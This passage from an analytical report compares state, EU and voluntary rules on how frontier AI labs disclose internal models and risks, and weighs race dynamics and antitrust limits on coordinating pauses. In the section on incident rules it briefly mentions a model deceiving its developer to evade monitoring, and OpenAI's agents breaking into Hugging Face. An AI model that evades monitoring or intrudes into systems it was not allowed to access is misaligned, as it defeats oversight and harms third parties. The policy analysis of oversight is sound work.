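Anthropic's announcement on 30 November is also a test of how rivals respond to restraint. If OpenAI or Google now postponed a training run and cited Anthropic's delay as a reason, this would support the models in which visible pauses encourage others to pause. If they brought their own runs forward, it would suggest they saw a chance to overtake. Google's November releases aren't evidence either way, because they came before the announcement.

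The opposite claim is that announcements attract capital, talent and imitation. It would be supported if researchers moved into the same field, rivals started similar projects, or investors cited a result such as OpenAI's mathematics when they funded a competitor. A rival's project would count only if it began after the announcement, since laboratories often work on the same ideas independently.

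Laboratories seem to copy one another's public commitments. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed Amodei's September pledge to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic. OpenAI was slower to put the pledge into practice. In mid-October Anthropic announced that METR already had access to its systems, while OpenAI said that month that it was still finalising contracts with assessors. This is evidence about pledges, not research spending, and both companies were under public pressure to act.

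News of rapid progress may draw some researchers to a laboratory and drive others away. CNBC reports that Amodei's September call for a slower pace followed the departure of researchers who had warned of existential threats from AI. The effect of an announcement on investors is also hard to separate from the effect of the progress itself, since investors might have learned of that progress in private.

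The claim that announcements encourage imitation seems the most plausible of these for the leading laboratories, because they are close together in the race and rivals can still make money from finishing second. There is too little evidence to say how large the effect is.

### Who learns what under the disclosure rules

A company can reveal its progress to the public, to rivals, or in confidence to a government or auditor. Anything it publishes also reaches its rivals, who can often learn more from it than ordinary readers. Confidential reports keep the information from rivals as long as they don't leak.

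SB 53 uses both methods. As Tam explains in *United States*, it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. Under the law, a company releases or "deploys" a model when it gives a third party access, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation. A model that only staff use therefore doesn't need its own public report.

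California receives more information about internal models than the public does. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

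These summaries cover risk rather than progress. The law doesn't require a company to report when it finished training a model, the model's test scores or how the company compares with a rival. A state official might infer some of this from a detailed summary, but could learn little from a brief one beyond what is already public.

New York's RAISE Act is very similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the internal-use summaries and may share them with other government bodies. SB 53's provision on sharing expressly allows California to pass on reports of incidents and complaints from employees, but doesn't mention internal-use summaries. A company in New York also needs the office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule, whereas in California it only has to inform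 the state. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement, but this covers their owners, addresses and contacts, not their models.

Illinois' SB 315 includes internal-use summaries like those in the other two states and adds a yearly independent audit, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2027 as the start date for the disclosure statement and whistleblower duties, and January 2028 for the framework and audits. The auditor must understand frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit checks whether a company follows the law and its own framework, but doesn't rank the company's internal models against those of other companies.

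The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission was scheduled to gain power to enforce these rules in August 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ training operations or learning that it will reach them. The Commission can therefore learn about a model while it is still in training, which the American state laws don't guarantee. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess the models' risks and report serious incidents. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice normally give the Commission a detailed risk report before releasing such a model.

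The EU rules are less clear about a model that never leaves the company. The Act excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, and its preamble exempts some purely internal uses. But the preamble also states that models with systemic risk, the category containing the most powerful ones, should always carry the relevant duties. A company and the Commission could reasonably disagree about how these provisions fit together.

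The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies promised to monitor models during training and after release, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check their controls, and to report the results to an independent committee of the board. Monitoring during training should cover some internal models, but the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions a separate presidential order from June that lets the government examine models before public release, also on a voluntary basis.

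Pledges to embed outside evaluators provide the most detailed access to internal models. In Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic describes giving six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. They can't see model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators get weaker terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

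| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What the public and rivals learn | What a government learns | What an auditor or evaluator learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Safety framework, and a risk summary at release | Internal-use risks about every three months, critical incidents within 15 days | No audit required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Same as in California | Internal-use risks about every three months, critical incidents within 72 hours | No audit required |
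| Illinois' SB 315 | Starts in stages from January 2027 | Similar to California, plus information from audits | Internal-use risks about every three months, critical incidents within 72 hours | Compliance with the law, yearly from 2028 |
| EU general-purpose AI rules | In force | Mainly a summary of training data | Notice of large models within two weeks, serious incidents without undue delay | Varies under the voluntary code |
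| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | No report required | No report required | Whether the company's controls work |
| Embedded evaluators | METR working at Anthropic, OpenAI finalising contracts in October | Findings, with redactions | No report required | Internal systems, at close to employee level |

The incident rules set short deadlines but cover a narrow set of incidents. In California and New York, a critical incident generally has to involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count if the deception greatly raises the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents physically harmed nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so a developer might not have to report a similar break-in.

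American rules may soon change. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The president has tried to limit state laws by executive order, and the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement with a similar aim. None of these efforts is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

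Several federal proposals would reveal more about how companies use AI to build AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to rewrite the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, to add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement and to override only weaker state laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that companies tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). Anthropic has drafted a bill that would give registered evaluators 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce about an imminent risk (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

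### The dispute over reporting

Supporters of mandatory reporting argue that governments can't respond to dangerous internal models they don't know about. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A government that knew of a dangerous model early could test its own defences or warn the operators of vulnerable networks. If laboratories had to report models only at release, the government might learn of the model months after the laboratory's staff had begun using it.

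Three months is still a long time in this industry. Anthropic now bars each newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on its successors for 14 days, except on safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. If a model finishes training at a random point in a three-month reporting cycle, the chance that the next report falls due during the wait is only about 15 per cent for 14 days, about 66 per cent for 60 days and close to certain for 90 days. A longer wait would make the existing reports more useful, provided companies included the new model in them.

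Reporting might also correct exaggerated fears. A laboratory that wrongly believes a rival is far ahead may take risks to catch up, and learning the truth could make it more careful. But it may not, as the missile gap showed when the United States continued its build-up after learning that it was ahead. The laboratories' fears may also be accurate. If Amodei is right about how little separates them, better information would mostly confirm that the race is close.

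Publishing capabilities could make things worse, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, unless the laboratories used the information to pause together. It is therefore more likely to help when rivals can match each other's restraint, and more likely to do harm when each expects the others to continue regardless.

Companies also worry about leaks of technical knowledge. Reuters reports that disputes arise because information that helps evaluators judge a model's dangers can also be valuable intellectual property. Redactions protect such information, but a company could also use them to hide embarrassing facts. California and New York require companies to justify the redactions in their published documents and keep the unredacted text for five years, which should discourage the worst abuses.

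Other critics distrust the regulators. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that Amodei's proposals do nothing to control the officials who would hold power over AI. He also argues that rules only large companies can afford to follow would help those companies shut out competitors. His second argument is weaker against the existing state laws, whose main reporting duties exempt developers with revenue below $500 million, but it would be stronger if later laws lowered that limit.

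### What confidential reporting leaves open

Confidential reports let officials learn about internal models without giving rivals technical knowledge or revealing that the race is close. But they can't calm a rival's mistaken fears, because the rival never sees them. An official could announce that one laboratory was far ahead, but that would reveal information the report was meant to keep confidential. If officials made announcements only when the gap was wide, laboratories would soon take silence as a sign of a close race, much as contestants become suspicious when a manager shares only convenient news.

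Requiring reports also doesn't by itself give officials the power to act on them. SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't let the state halt a model because a risk summary is alarming. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest size covered by the law's main duties. The federal bill Anthropic drafted would let the Department of Commerce ask a judge to stop a model, but only if the model posed a near-term risk of catastrophe.

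Outsiders may be unable to compare several companies' reports because each company chooses its own tests and thresholds. An evaluator working inside two companies could solve this by giving both companies' internal models the same test. The evaluator would then know how the models compared, which neither company would know, and its staff could carelessly reveal to one company that it was behind. To prevent this, the evaluator would need separate teams or strict limits on what its staff could share.

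Evaluators also depend on the companies they examine. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, which Anthropic chose as an embedded evaluator, is also Anthropic's business partner. Two of the three employees OpenAI dismissed in October believed they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is correct, staff who fear dismissal are less likely to tell an evaluator about a problem.

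Companies could instead share information directly, but competition law limits this. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts can treat exchanges of sensitive information between competitors as evidence of such an agreement or as unlawful in themselves. EU law has similar limits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler on technology for cleaning diesel emissions. The three had exchanged sensitive information and avoided competing to clean emissions better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the arrangement.

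Working together on safety research and common testing standards carries less legal risk for AI companies than exchanging release dates or training plans. The companies that signed the White House accord promised to meet regularly to set standards, and they could do this work at those meetings. But the information that would best help them coordinate a pause, such as when each plans its next training run, is the most likely to worry a competition authority. An agreement to delay those runs could look like an agreement to limit innovation, even if the companies made it for safety reasons.

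Companies could reduce this risk by sending their plans to a government agency or independent evaluator that released only combined results. With just a few leading laboratories, however, each could subtract its own figures and learn a good deal about the others. Sharing plans through an evaluator can also count as an illegal exchange if the companies use the evaluator to coordinate. A waiting period set by Congress would avoid much of this problem because each laboratory would be following the law instead of an agreement with its rivals.
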